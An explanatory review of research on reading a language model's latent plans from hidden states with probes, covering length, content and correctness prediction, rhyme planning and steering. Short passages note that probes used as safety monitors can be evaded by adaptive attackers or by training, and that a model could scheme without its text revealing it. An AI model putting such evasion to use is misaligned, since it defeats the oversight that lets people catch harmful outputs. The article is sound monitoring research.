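# Using a language model's latent plans to monitor and steer what it writes

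## Latent plans, hidden states and probes

A language model writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before it writes the first token, it has already turned the prompt into many internal numbers. Researchers can use these numbers to predict properties of the whole response better than chance, such as its length or final answer. In the loose sense common in this literature, a *latent plan* is any property of the coming response that can be predicted this way. In the narrower, strict sense, it is an internal representation of a word or concept the model has not yet written, which causes the model to produce that word or concept later and to prepare for it in the text before it.

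Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, gave a model the opening sentence of a story and asked for one more sentence that introduces a new animal. When the opening was about a big car named Dependable, the model wrote about the car cruising down a highway, then introduced a chatty parrot. Using many such openings, the researchers trained a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict from the model's internal numbers which of four common animals would appear. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the probe predicted the animal more accurately than the one in four expected from random guessing. The researchers had excluded every response with an animal in its first two words, so the probe could not succeed just by detecting the word the model was about to write.

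### What a model computes before it writes

A model passes its text through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes, for each token, a list of numbers called a *hidden state* or activation. The smallest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so it computes about 131,000 of these numbers per token. Each layer computes a token's hidden state from that token's hidden state in the layer below and, through a mechanism called attention, from those of earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state of the last token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process until it picks an end marker. Picking the most probable token every time is called *greedy decoding*. *Sampling* instead draws a token at random according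 to the probabilities.

The last token of the prompt is the natural place to look for a forecast of the whole response. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that the hidden state there summarises the prompt before the model has generated anything. That state is also only one linear step from the first token of the answer, so a property that can be read from the first token is a poor test of whether the model plans ahead.

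Training rewards a model for predicting the next token, so it is not obvious why a hidden state should carry information about a token forty positions later. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) proposes two explanations. Under *pre-caching*, the model computes something that doesn't help at the current position but helps at a later one. Training can produce this because later predictions use earlier hidden states, so training on an error in a later prediction also adjusts the earlier computation. Under *breadcrumbs*, whatever helps predict the next token also happens to help predict later ones. For example, if a story is set at a pond, that fact makes "water" more likely now and "frog" more likely ten words later, without the model preparing for the later word.

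To separate pre-caching from breadcrumbs, Wu and colleagues trained a small model, GPT-2, while blocking the error signal that runs from later tokens back to earlier hidden states, so the model could not learn to pre-cache. Its prediction loss was 3.40, slightly worse than the ordinary version's 3.28 (lower is better), whereas a model with no access to earlier tokens scored 5.33. Breadcrumbs seem to account for most of the benefit of earlier tokens at that size, although pre-caching mattered more in larger models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

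Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, identify another reason that models compute features that don't help at the current position, which they call circuit sharing. A model applies the same weights at every position, so a feature that is useful in one place also gets computed in places where it is useless. They also found that in Gemma 2, an open model from Google, features that mainly affect later predictions tended to help less in guessing tokens several places ahead. This negative correlation again favours breadcrumbs. These findings come from small models and short distances, and larger models may well prepare more. But the results show that predicting a later word from a hidden state isn't enough to establish that the model prepared that word.

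*Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* (2026) argues that if a model can determine when to emit the end marker, its internal states must encode signals about the eventual length. But a model could stop in the right place with a hidden state that marks the end only when the end arrives, so the argument doesn't show that the model represents the length from the start. Only measurement can settle whether early states do.

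### How a probe reads a hidden state

A probe takes a hidden state as input and returns a prediction, while the language model itself stays unchanged. When the target is a property of text that the model has not yet written, the probe is a *planning probe*. The simplest kind is linear, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives its usual form:

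p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, w contains one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the property holds.

Suppose that hidden states had two numbers instead of 4,096, and that the property is "the new animal will be an owl". Let w = (1.5, −2) and b = −0.5. A prompt that produces the hidden state (1, −0.5) gives z = 1.5 + 1 − 0.5 = 2, so p is 0.88. A prompt that produces (0.5, 1) gives z = 0.75 − 2 − 0.5 = −1.75, so p is 0.15. The points where z equals zero form a straight line, and if the probe is accurate, the hidden states for owl stories lie on one side of it.

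Training finds w and b by penalising bad guesses. The penalty is −ln(p) when an owl appears and −ln(1 − p) when it does not. For the first prompt, the penalty is 0.13 if the animal is an owl and 2.13 if it is any other animal. An optimiser adjusts w and b until the average penalty over the training examples stops falling. A probe that predicts which of four animals will appear computes one score for each, and a probe that predicts a quantity such as length outputs a number.

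Researchers keep probes small because a powerful probe might itself compute the property from whatever the hidden state records about the prompt, in which case its success would reveal little about the model. Dong and colleagues used probes slightly larger than linear ones, with a single intermediate layer of 1 to 1,024 units, and reported test scores for the best combination of probe size and model layer. Probes can also overfit, since thousands of weights can fit the noise in a few hundred examples. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* describes one remedy, compressing each hidden state from 2,048 numbers to 16 before fitting the probe.

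### Where the labels come from

The training labels come from the model's own answers. Dong and colleagues run a prompt through the model and store the hidden states at the end of the prompt. The model then answers by greedy decoding, and they apply a fixed rule to the finished answer to get a label, which they pair with the stored states. The rule may count tokens, count markers such as "Step 1" and "Step 2" in a maths solution, find the animal, or extract the letter the model chose in a multiple-choice question. They use 60% of the examples to train the probe, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.

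This kind of label records what the model did, which may differ from what it should have done. If the model picks B and the right option is C, the label for "chosen answer" is B. Dong and colleagues label two of their six properties by comparing the model's answer with an answer key instead. They call one of these "answer confidence", but its label is only whether the model's option was correct.

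The results come from filtered data that is tidier than real traffic. Besides stories that mention an animal early, Dong and colleagues discard those with no animal or several, keep only the four animals that each model names most often, drop responses above 1,000 tokens, and balance the data so that each animal is equally common. They also enlarge the data by cutting some answers off several tokens before the revealing word and storing the hidden states at the cut, so some examples come from partway through an answer. They use greedy decoding, which yields one answer per prompt, whereas under sampling the same prompt may lead to an owl on one run and a rabbit on the next. To handle this, they suggest averaging the label over, say, ten samples, or training the probe to predict the whole distribution, but they leave both for later work.

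### Scoring a probe

For example, a monitor might score five responses by how likely they are to go wrong. The two that do go wrong have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and the three that are fine have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

*AUROC* is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Here the bad case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is convenient for comparing probes because it doesn't require a threshold, but it is less informative about how a probe performs in use.

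A monitor flags responses that score above a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags the responses with scores of 0.9 and 0.6. It catches one of the two bad responses (a recall of 0.5), and one of its two flags is correct (a precision of 0.5). *F1* combines these as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is also 0.5 here. In Dong and colleagues' balanced data, F1 coincides with accuracy, so the chance baseline is 0.25 for four animals and 0.5 for a yes-or-no property. For length, they report correlations between predicted and actual values.

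The *false-alarm rate* is the share of acceptable responses that the monitor flags, one in three in the example. Whether a monitor is usable tends to depend on this rate, because most responses are acceptable. Suppose 100 of 10,000 responses are bad, and a monitor catches 80 of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It will also flag 495 good responses, so only about one alarm in seven will be genuine. A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee that acting on the alarms will help. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites earlier work in which a critic with an AUROC of 0.94 could lower an agent's success rate once its verdicts triggered interventions.

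### What the readings might be for

Dong and colleagues propose three groups of uses. A provider could allocate computation according to the expected length and complexity of a response. A system could stop early, or retrieve documents and try again, when the internal signal indicates low confidence or a likely error. An application could show users a progress estimate for a long task or suggest breaking a hard problem into parts.

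The first of these is perhaps the easiest to justify. Servers handle many requests in parallel and can pack them better with an estimate of which will run long. Many existing predictors make this estimate by running a separate text encoder over the prompt. *LEAP* (2026) describes a scheduler that instead reads the estimate from a hidden state the serving model has already computed. It cautions that a smaller prediction error does not by itself establish faster service.

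The safety uses are more ambitious. In a lay summary of their paper, Dong and colleagues imagine catching harmful biases and factual errors in advance, and a "safety brake" that intervenes when a model is about to produce dangerous instructions. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) presents early-warning systems that use hidden states, before the model produces any output, to predict behaviours such as declining a question or breaking a required format. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) raises the further concern that a model that plans without writing the plan down could scheme without alerting monitors that see only its text. Steering goes further by changing hidden states during generation to change the response.

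At least one large product, Gemini, already uses probes as monitors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and reports that its findings informed the ones Google DeepMind has deployed. Probes are cheaper than using a second language model as the monitor, which could double the cost, because they reuse hidden states that the first model computes anyway. The Gemini probes are evidence that probing is practical at scale, but they don't show that a probe can predict what a response will say, because they classify the user's input.

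### What the proposals assume

Between "a probe predicts this property" and "we can monitor and control the model with it" lie several further claims. Spelled out, the full argument needs six premises:

1. The property is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from hidden states.
2. The reading adds something to what the prompt and the text so far already show.
3. The reading comes in time to act on.
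4. The model uses the information that the probe reads.
5. Changing that information changes the output as intended.
6. The signal survives optimisation, whether by training, by selection or by an attacker.

Decodability has the most supporting evidence, but it is not guaranteed. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), probes used to predict the future hidden states of a 0.3-billion-parameter model gave inconclusive results about long-range structure.

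Showing that hidden states add information beyond the visible text is harder, because a weak text baseline can exaggerate their advantage. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports an attempt to predict, 48 tokens into a model's reasoning, whether its answer to a logic question would be correct. Simple surface features of the text gave an AUROC of 0.515, and hidden states added 0.243. The advantage shrank to 0.118 when the baseline was a word-frequency classifier given the prompt and the same 48 tokens. A fine-tuned language model was a stronger text baseline still, and across questions the hidden states did not beat every text-based predictor.

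A monitor that runs before a response is written can warn earlier, but it lacks what is often the best evidence, the response itself. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tried to detect wrong answers to trivia questions in seven models. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the probabilities the model assigned to its own answer tokens gave an AUROC of 0.752, while the best probe reached 0.671. However, those probabilities are available only once there is an answer, and a probe can run before then. For failures that begin partway through a response, *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) counts an alarm as early only if it precedes the *onset*, the first token of the failure. It compares the result with random alarms at the same false-alarm budget, because a monitor that fires at random sometimes fires early too.

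A probe can correctly detect information in a hidden state that the model doesn't use. In an example from *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026), a probe may report "plural" even if plurality isn't what makes the model write "run" rather than "runs". Researchers test whether the model uses the information by intervening. One method, *activation patching*, replaces a hidden state in one run with the corresponding state from another run to see whether the output changes. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes planning-compatible representations, which probing can find, from causally active planning sites, which require patching to establish.

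Kramár and colleagues concede that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt to the probe. Developers could also accidentally make a probe unreliable if they trained a model to avoid triggering it and the model learned to produce the same bad responses from different hidden states.

Monitoring requires fewer of these premises than steering does. Suppose a probe predicts errors only because it detects medical questions, on which the model does badly. It may still work well as a monitor if it gives the operator information that the prompt does not, does so early enough to be useful, and keeps working when people have reasons to evade it. The model does not need to use the signal that the probe detects. The same probe is useless for steering, because making a hidden state look less medical does not supply the right answer.

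In the two-number example, adding half of w to the second hidden state, (0.5, 1), moves it to (1.25, 0) and raises the probe's estimate from 0.15 to 0.80. The estimate would rise by that much whatever the language model went on to write, because it is calculated from the hidden state alone. Roy and colleagues tested whether such a change could correct the answers of their seven models. They added a direction derived from the probe to the hidden state at six different strengths and counted how many wrong answers became right. None did in any of the models. They intervened at only one layer and one position, so a broader intervention might work, but that would need separate evidence, because the probe's accuracy doesn't show whether it would.

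## What can be predicted about a response before it is written

The animal stories are one of six tasks in the study that Dong and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. All six follow one scheme. The rule that labels a finished response y is the *attribute rule*, g(y), and a probe h has to predict its value from H, the hidden state of one layer at the last token of the prompt:

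h(H) → g(y)

Dong and colleagues conclude that the model exhibits "response planning" if the predictions are better than trivial. This is a latent plan in the loose sense. Their definition does not require the model to use the information, and they leave the question of whether it does to future work.

### Six properties of a response

Dong and colleagues group the properties into *structure* (length and the number of reasoning steps), *content* (the animal and the multiple-choice letter) and *behaviour* (the two properties that need an answer key). Each property has two datasets, so that a probe trained on one can be tested on the other.

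| Property | What the rule records | Main dataset | Second dataset | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length | number of tokens | UltraChat | AlpacaEval | correlation of 0 |
| Reasoning steps | number of steps, up to 8 | GSM8K | MATH | correlation of 0 |
| Story character | one of four animals | TinyStories | ROCStories | 0.25 |
| Multiple-choice answer | a letter from A to E | CommonsenseQA | SocialIQA | 0.20 |
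| Correctness ("answer confidence") | right or wrong | MedMCQA | ARC-Challenge | 0.50 |
| Factual consistency | whether the model's stance fits the truth | CREAK | FEVER | 0.50 |

A property qualifies only if the first token of the response does not reveal it. Dong and colleagues give the example of a model that must answer yes or no in the language of the question. A probe that only detects French could predict "oui/non" rather than "yes/no" without detecting any plan. To prevent this, they make the model write something else first. On a commonsense question about where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are, the model explains its choice in a short sentence before naming an option. On a medical exam question, it writes an analysis first. To test factual consistency, they have it discuss a statement, such as the claim that Warner Bros. made *The Wizard of Oz*, and then say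 whether it supports the statement or is unsure. Since the prompt offers "unsure" where one might expect "against", this label seems to mix mistaken beliefs with caution.

The researchers tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2) and the four corresponding *base models*, which were trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The prompts for the base models therefore include a few worked examples. Each reported score is for the best of more than 300 combinations of probe size and layer, averaged over three random seeds. The scores are fair if the researchers used validation data to choose the best combination, as is usual, though they don't say so explicitly.

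### Scores within and across datasets

Dong and colleagues report the correlations for length and reasoning steps for all eight models. The table gives Spearman's correlation, which compares the predicted order of the responses with their actual order. A value of 1 means the two orders agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated. "Same" means the test prompts came from the dataset used for training, and "new" means they came from the second dataset.

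| Model | Length, same | Length, new | Steps, same | Steps, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, chat | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2-7B, chat | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2-7B, base | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Llama-2-7B, chat | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Llama-2-7B, base | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3-8B, chat | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
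| Llama-3-8B, base | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

Response length is very predictable in chat models as long as the prompts stay similar. For the Qwen2 chat model, the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual length is 0.85, so a linear fit to the predictions explains about 72% of the variation in length. On the new dataset, the correlation drops to 0.57 and the share explained to about 32%. If a scheduler uses length predictions tuned on one kind of traffic, they could explain less than half as much of the variation on another.

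Dong and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models encode structure better than base models do. The figures for length support this, although part of the gap may come from the narrower spread of lengths for the base models, which tends to lower a correlation. Their predicted lengths run only to 400 or 500 tokens, compared with 800 or 1,000 for the chat models. The figures for reasoning steps don't support the conclusion. The Qwen2 base model slightly outscores its chat version on the same dataset, and on the new dataset every base model matches or beats its chat counterpart. The Llama-2 chat model has a Pearson correlation of 0.12 on the new dataset and a Spearman correlation of 0.47, so its probe put the problems in a roughly sensible order, but some of the predicted counts must have been far off.

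On the four classification tasks, both kinds of model score above chance, within and across datasets. The researchers show these results as bars without printed values, so it is easier to see that the scores are above chance than by how much.

The correlations for length are also harder to interpret because some of the examples come from partway through a response. If the label for these examples is the number of tokens still to come (for reasoning steps, the researchers do count the remaining steps), a probe could reach a respectable correlation just by distinguishing responses that are nearly over from those that have not begun. Dong and colleagues don't report what share of the data these examples make up, or a separate correlation for states at the end of the prompt.

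### Layers, probe sizes and model sizes

Dong and colleagues also trained probes on each layer separately. The probes predict length and step count poorly from the early layers, best from the middle layers and somewhat less well from the last layers. They predict the animal and the letter best from later layers, with accuracy rising suddenly in some models and gradually in others. They predict correctness and factual consistency about equally well from every layer except the first few.

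The build-up of a signal over the layers does not show that it comes from learned computation rather than "simple statistical correlations", although they argue that it does. A chat model's prompt always ends with the same template marker, so the numbers that enter the first layer at that position are the same for every prompt, and a probe can learn nothing from them. Everything the later layers hold there about the prompt has arrived through attention, including facts that nobody would call a plan, such as the language of the question. The signal for those facts should also build up over the layers.

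The probe's accuracy at predicting correctness levels off after only a few layers, when the model is unlikely to have worked out an answer. The probe is more likely picking up the topic or difficulty of the question.

Small probes were enough for all six tasks. Scores stopped improving at about 8 intermediate units for behaviour, 16 for structure and 32 for content, and no task gained from more than 128. This makes it less likely that the probes worked out the properties through elaborate calculations of their own.

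To study model size, the researchers used ten chat models from four families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and tested only length and the animal. Predictions improved with model size within each family, but not across families. Larger models may plan better, but they also have wider hidden states and more layers in which to search for the best probe, and the comparison doesn't separate these explanations. Dong and colleagues left out the behaviour tasks because large models answered too many questions correctly to yield balanced data. The study therefore doesn't show whether errors become easier or harder to foresee as models grow, which is what an operator concerned with safety would most like to know.

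### The dip in the middle of a response

To test whether the signal persists while the model writes, Dong and colleagues applied their trained probes at evenly spaced points in the response for two tasks. The points covered the whole response in the medical task, but ended at the token before the animal's name in the animal task. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end.

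They read this as three phases, in which the model begins with an overview of its response, then attends to local wording, and finally has written enough text to make the outcome plain. But the dip could also come from how the probes were trained. In the animal task, the training states came from the end of the prompt and from shortly before the revealing word, so the probes had the least training on the middle of the response. Hidden states there may hold the same information in a somewhat different form. Training new probes at each position would show whether the information fades or the old probes just fit it badly. Until then, the dip is mainly a reason for caution when training a probe at one position and using it at another.

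### What the comparisons leave out

Dong and colleagues compare their probes only with chance and with the model's own estimates. In separate runs, they asked each chat model to estimate the length of its answer in tokens, and gave the base models examples with the lengths filled in. They did the same for the animal. The base models' estimates were about as good as random guesses, or worse. The chat models' estimates were only slightly better, and much less accurate than the probes' predictions.

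Dong and colleagues take this to mean that models encode more about their plans than they can explicitly access. But the comparison favoured the probe, which was trained on many labelled examples of that model's responses. A chat model had to estimate without examples, in a unit people seldom use. The result shows that asking the model is a poor substitute for probing, at least with this prompt, but it is weaker evidence that the model cannot access the information.

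The study has no baseline that uses only the text of the prompt, even though prompts often contain clues about the response. A person can guess from the question alone that Sammy will go to the "populated areas", and a classifier could probably learn to do so too. A long word problem tends to need more steps than a short one, and an opening sentence set at a pond makes a frog likely. The precautions against first-token shortcuts don't stop a probe from relying on these clues, because they only cover the start of the response.

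The transfer between datasets shows that the probes learned more than the quirks of one dataset, but it also leaves open whether they detect a plan. GSM8K and MATH both consist of maths problems, and the link between a problem's wording and the number of steps could carry over from one to the other just as a plan would. The experiments show that a small probe can recover these properties from a hidden state, but not how much of this a reader could have predicted from the prompt alone.

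### One prompt, several possible answers

Because all the labels come from greedy decoding, the prompt determines every property of the response, whether or not the model represents any of it in advance. A successful probe shows that a property is easy to extract at the point where the probe is applied, but it does not establish that the model has made a decision.

Deployed chat models usually sample, and then the prompt no longer determines the response. Dong and colleagues defend greedy labels as an approximation, on the grounds that greedy decoding reflects the model's most probable output. This can fail even in a simple case. Suppose a story continues with "A" with probability 0.6 or "Two" with probability 0.4. After "A" comes "owl" with probability 0.55 or "fox" with 0.45, and after "Two" always comes "rabbits". Greedy decoding picks "A" and then "owl", so the label is "owl". Under sampling,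 the probabilities are:

- owl: 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33
- fox: 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27
- rabbit: 0.4 × 1 = 0.40

The most likely animal is a rabbit. A probe that perfectly predicted the animal chosen by greedy decoding would be right in only a third of sampled runs. No probe that reads the end of the prompt could be right in more than 40% of them, because the random draws come later. Under sampling, a plan for this prompt can therefore only be a set of probabilities, here for a rabbit, an owl or a fox.

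Dong and colleagues therefore propose two remedies, averaging and distributional probing. Averaging suits quantities like length, but the mean can be misleading. If a model refuses a request in 20 tokens half of the time and answers in 800 the other half, the average is 410 tokens, a length that never occurs. Distributional probing avoids this because its target would be the observed share of each animal or each range of lengths. With only ten responses, however, an estimate of the rabbit's 0.40 share would typically be off by about 0.15, and reducing that error requires more samples and therefore more computation. Dong and colleagues tried neither remedy, so we can't tell from their scores how well a probe would predict the response a user receives from a sampling model.

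### From the next few tokens to the next paragraph

Much of the earlier research looked only a few tokens ahead. In *Future Lens* (2023), Pal and colleagues used a single hidden state to approximate a model's predictions for tokens beyond the next one. In 2024, Wu and colleagues distinguished pre-caching from breadcrumbs. Their distinction also applies to the six properties, since a successful probe doesn't show which of the two made a property readable. *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations* (2024), by Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues, looked further ahead. Dong and colleagues summarise it as finding that tokens where the context shifts may encode information about the next paragraph.

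Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *PARASCOPES*, built on that work and tried to recover whole paragraphs instead of chosen labels. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write up to a million texts and saved its hidden states at the breaks between paragraphs. The texts were sampled, though at a low *temperature* of 0.3, a setting that keeps the model close to its most probable words. The researchers then turned the saved states back into text in two ways:

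- *Continuation* needs no training. The researchers give a fresh copy of the model an empty context with only a paragraph break, replace the hidden states at that break with the saved ones, and let the model write up to 128 tokens.
- *Autoencoder decoding* uses SONAR, a system that compresses text into a vector of 1,024 numbers and can expand the vector into text again. A linear map learns to predict the SONAR vector of the coming paragraph from the hidden states, and SONAR's decoder turns the prediction into words.

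For comparison, the model received only the first few tokens of the real paragraph and guessed the rest. A text-embedding model scored each result by its similarity to the real paragraph. An empty context scored 0.20, continuation 0.43, five revealed tokens 0.50 and autoencoder decoding 0.55. When the model wrote the paragraph again with the full preceding text, it scored 0.82. So the hidden states at the break were about as useful for predicting the paragraph as its first five tokens.

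This measure may somewhat overstate how well the method works. Pochinkov and colleagues note that embedding models give extra weight to the first few tokens of a text, which a hidden state should predict best. To compare finer features, they also had GPT-4o-mini grade the results for subject and detail. With autoencoder decoding, 76% of the paragraphs were at least in a field related to that of the original, against 51% for ten revealed tokens and 4% for an empty context. But only 3% of the autoencoder paragraphs shared moderately specific details with the original, compared with 15% for continuation, 17% for five revealed tokens and 79% for paragraphs rewritten with the full context.

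The subject score is the less impressive one, because successive paragraphs of an article usually share a subject. A hidden state that encoded only the article's subject would score well. The revealed-token baselines can't rule this out, since they aren't given the earlier text. A fairer baseline would predict the next paragraph's subject from the preceding paragraph.

Two further experiments partly answer this objection by having the model write two paragraphs on unrelated subjects. In one, the model writes about cleaning a house and then about either kidney disease or monster trucks. At the paragraph break, the researchers combined the lower layers of one run with the upper layers of the other to see which subject the model wrote about next. Layers about 60% to 80% of the way through the model had the most influence, which roughly matches the later layers where Dong and colleagues found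 content.

In the other experiment, Pochinkov and colleagues traced when the second subject appears by applying the continuation method to each token near the break in texts by Gemma-2-9B. Averaged over 20 pairs of subjects, the similarity of the continuations to the second paragraph was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. They call the model relatively myopic because it seems to start planning the next paragraph only when it reaches it. But their method would produce a similar pattern if a plan were present earlier without yet affecting the output. A state taken from the middle of a sentence about house cleaning makes the model finish that sentence, even if the state also contains information about monster trucks. The second subject was also in the prompt, so the model could retrieve it through attention when needed, with little benefit from storing a copy at every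 token.

### Whole outlines

Pochinkov and colleagues tried to predict an outline of the entire response, the longest range they tested. They had a larger model summarise each text in a few bullet points, then trained a linear map to predict the outline's SONAR vector from the hidden states just after the prompt. The predicted outline matched the subject at least moderately in 54% of cases. Only 24% shared even minimal detail, compared with 57% when predicting the next paragraph.

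Pochinkov and colleagues suspect that the 3-billion-parameter model doesn't plan at this scale, and cite the late appearance of the second subject as support. But they observed that late appearance in a different model, using a method that could miss dormant plans. The decoder may also be at fault. The prompts in this experiment state the kind of text, its title, the topics to cover and the approximate length, yet the decoded outline often missed the subject. The method's failure to find finer plans is therefore weak evidence that the model has none. SONAR is also a sentence encoder, so one of its vectors may not represent a list of several points well.

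Together with the scores for length, these results suggest that probes can predict coarse properties of a response much further ahead than its specific content. For example, a probe can predict that a response will be long, but current methods cannot predict the details of its third paragraph. This limits monitoring, because whether a response is harmful or false often depends on details.

### Early plans that change

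Even an accurate reading of an early plan may mislead if the plan changes. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, propose a reason why it might. They treat the model as weighing possible complete responses s to a prompt I in some domain φ, according to Bayes' rule:

P(s | I, φ) ∝ P(I | s, φ) × P(s | φ)

The last term is the model's prior, its general habits in that kind of task. The term before it, the likelihood, measures how well a response fits this particular prompt. Yan and colleagues argue that prompts written by people differ subtly from the text that models produce, so a model is less certain which response fits them. The likelihood is then spread over many responses, and the early plan depends mostly on the prior. As the response grows, the context contains more of the model's own text, and the likelihood concentrates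 on fewer responses. The plan shifts towards a response that fits the prompt and then settles.

If this is right, early hidden states should predict distant text poorly, and predictions over a fixed distance should improve as the response goes on. To test this, Yan and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to guess the heights of random British adults, one after another. Using greedy decoding, each model produced 69 sequences of 60 numbers, each starting from a different value. The researchers then used linear regression to predict later numbers from earlier hidden states. R², the share of variation the regression accounts for, fell steeply with distance. At a fixed distance of eight tokens (the third number ahead), R² rose over the sequence to nearly 0.8 for Llama and almost 1.0 for Qwen.

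These values may not measure the strength of a plan, for two reasons. First, each regression at a fixed position had 69 examples and about 4,000 inputs. The method penalises the use of many inputs, but Yan and colleagues report how well it fits and describe no test on held-out sequences, so the values may be inflated. Second, greedy decoding can make a model repeat a pattern. If the heights begin to cycle, the third number ahead can be predicted from the current one without any plan. The instruction to make independent guesses doesn't prevent this, and a regression on the visible numbers would have revealed it.

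The rising curve also measures something different from the high-low-high curve that Dong and colleagues found, so the two need not conflict. Dong and colleagues track one target, such as the animal, which gets closer as the model writes, while Yan and colleagues keep the distance constant, so the target changes. A broad property could be readable from the start even if the exact number three places ahead becomes predictable only later.

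Yan and colleagues' second experiment looks directly for bias in the first number a model writes. They showed the models 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve, with one of seven means between −50 and 50, and asked them to continue the series. With a true mean of 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.91. Later numbers moved back towards the mean, sometimes after overshooting it. The researchers then replaced the 64 examples with numbers the model had generated. According to their account, this familiar context should remove the initial bias, and with a mean of 10 Llama's first number rose to 9.39.

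Results in the other conditions were mixed. For Llama, the model's own numbers clearly reduced the bias at means of 50, 10 and 0, but made the first number less accurate at 30 and −30. For Qwen, the difference between the two kinds of context was not statistically significant at any of the seven means. The experiment also recorded only what the models wrote, so it can't show that an internal plan changed. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that both tasks involve strings of numbers and that ordinary prose may behave differently. If early plans do shift in prose, a monitor would need to keep taking readings as the model writes, because a single reading at the end of the prompt would miss the change.

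## When a prediction counts as a plan

Suppose a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Once it has written 6, a probe can predict that it will write 26 ten numbers later, because the probe only has to read the 6 and add 20. The model just adds 2 each time, so it needs no representation of 26 until it reaches 24, and nothing it writes before then prepares for 26. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen use such a counting model to argue that future text can be decodable even if the model never planned it.

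### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen reserve the term *latent planning* for the strict sense, in which an internal representation of a future word or concept has two effects:

- *Forward planning*: the representation causes the model to write that word or concept at least two tokens later.
- *Backward planning*: the same representation causes the model to write text before the target that makes the target fit.

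The paper illustrates the difference between forward and backward planning with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent Austin at the token "Texas". If deleting that representation stops the model from writing "Austin" two tokens later, the model is planning forward. But the model can predict the "is" in between without representing the capital. It is planning backward only if the representation of Austin also helps to produce "is".

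The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant" is a better test because the article depends on the noun. "A" is more common than "an", so a model that chose the article without regard to the profession would usually do best with "a". If a representation of "accountant" makes the model write "an", that representation affects the article as well as the noun.

Backward planning also matters for steering. When a changed plan gives the model a new target word, the sentence may not fit that word unless the model also adjusts the words leading up to it.

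A probe can't test either condition, so researchers have to intervene. If they patch in a hidden state from another run (the *donor*) and the output takes on a property of the donor's output, something in that state caused the change. Patching swaps the whole state, so it doesn't show which part mattered. Adding a *steering vector*, a direction associated with the property, is more selective, but researchers first have to find the right direction.

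### A rhyme planned at the line break

The best-known evidence for both kinds of planning comes from a rhyming couplet in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line before looking for a last word that rhymed and made sense.

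To trace what happened, they trained a *transcoder*, a second network that imitates part of the model's computation using *features*. A feature is a number that is zero on most tokens and ideally becomes active for only one concept, such as the word "rabbit". Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the line-break token, before the second line began. The "rabbit" features then contributed to the choice of that line's last word.

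The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features in the original model and activated a "green" feature that they had found in another poem. This changed the probable last word, but only when they intervened at the line break.

Lindsey and colleagues looked for backward planning by tracing what led the model to write "like" in the middle of the line. They found that the "rabbit" features promoted other features that become active before comparisons such as "like a". When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote wording that suited "habit".

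They also injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. Some of the new lines lead naturally to their last word, such as "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which follows "The silver moon casts its gentle light", but others do not, such as "who tried to be helpful and green", from a poem about a bot named Claude. One line listed as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal more than the word.

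Injecting a feature shows what it can do, but not how often the model relies on it. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the rest, either the transcoder missed the features or the model didn't plan. They also report that their tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose the examples they present from these successes. The rabbit couplet is good evidence that a model can plan a rhyme, but weak evidence of how common such planning is. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment, because Anthropic has not released the model's weights.

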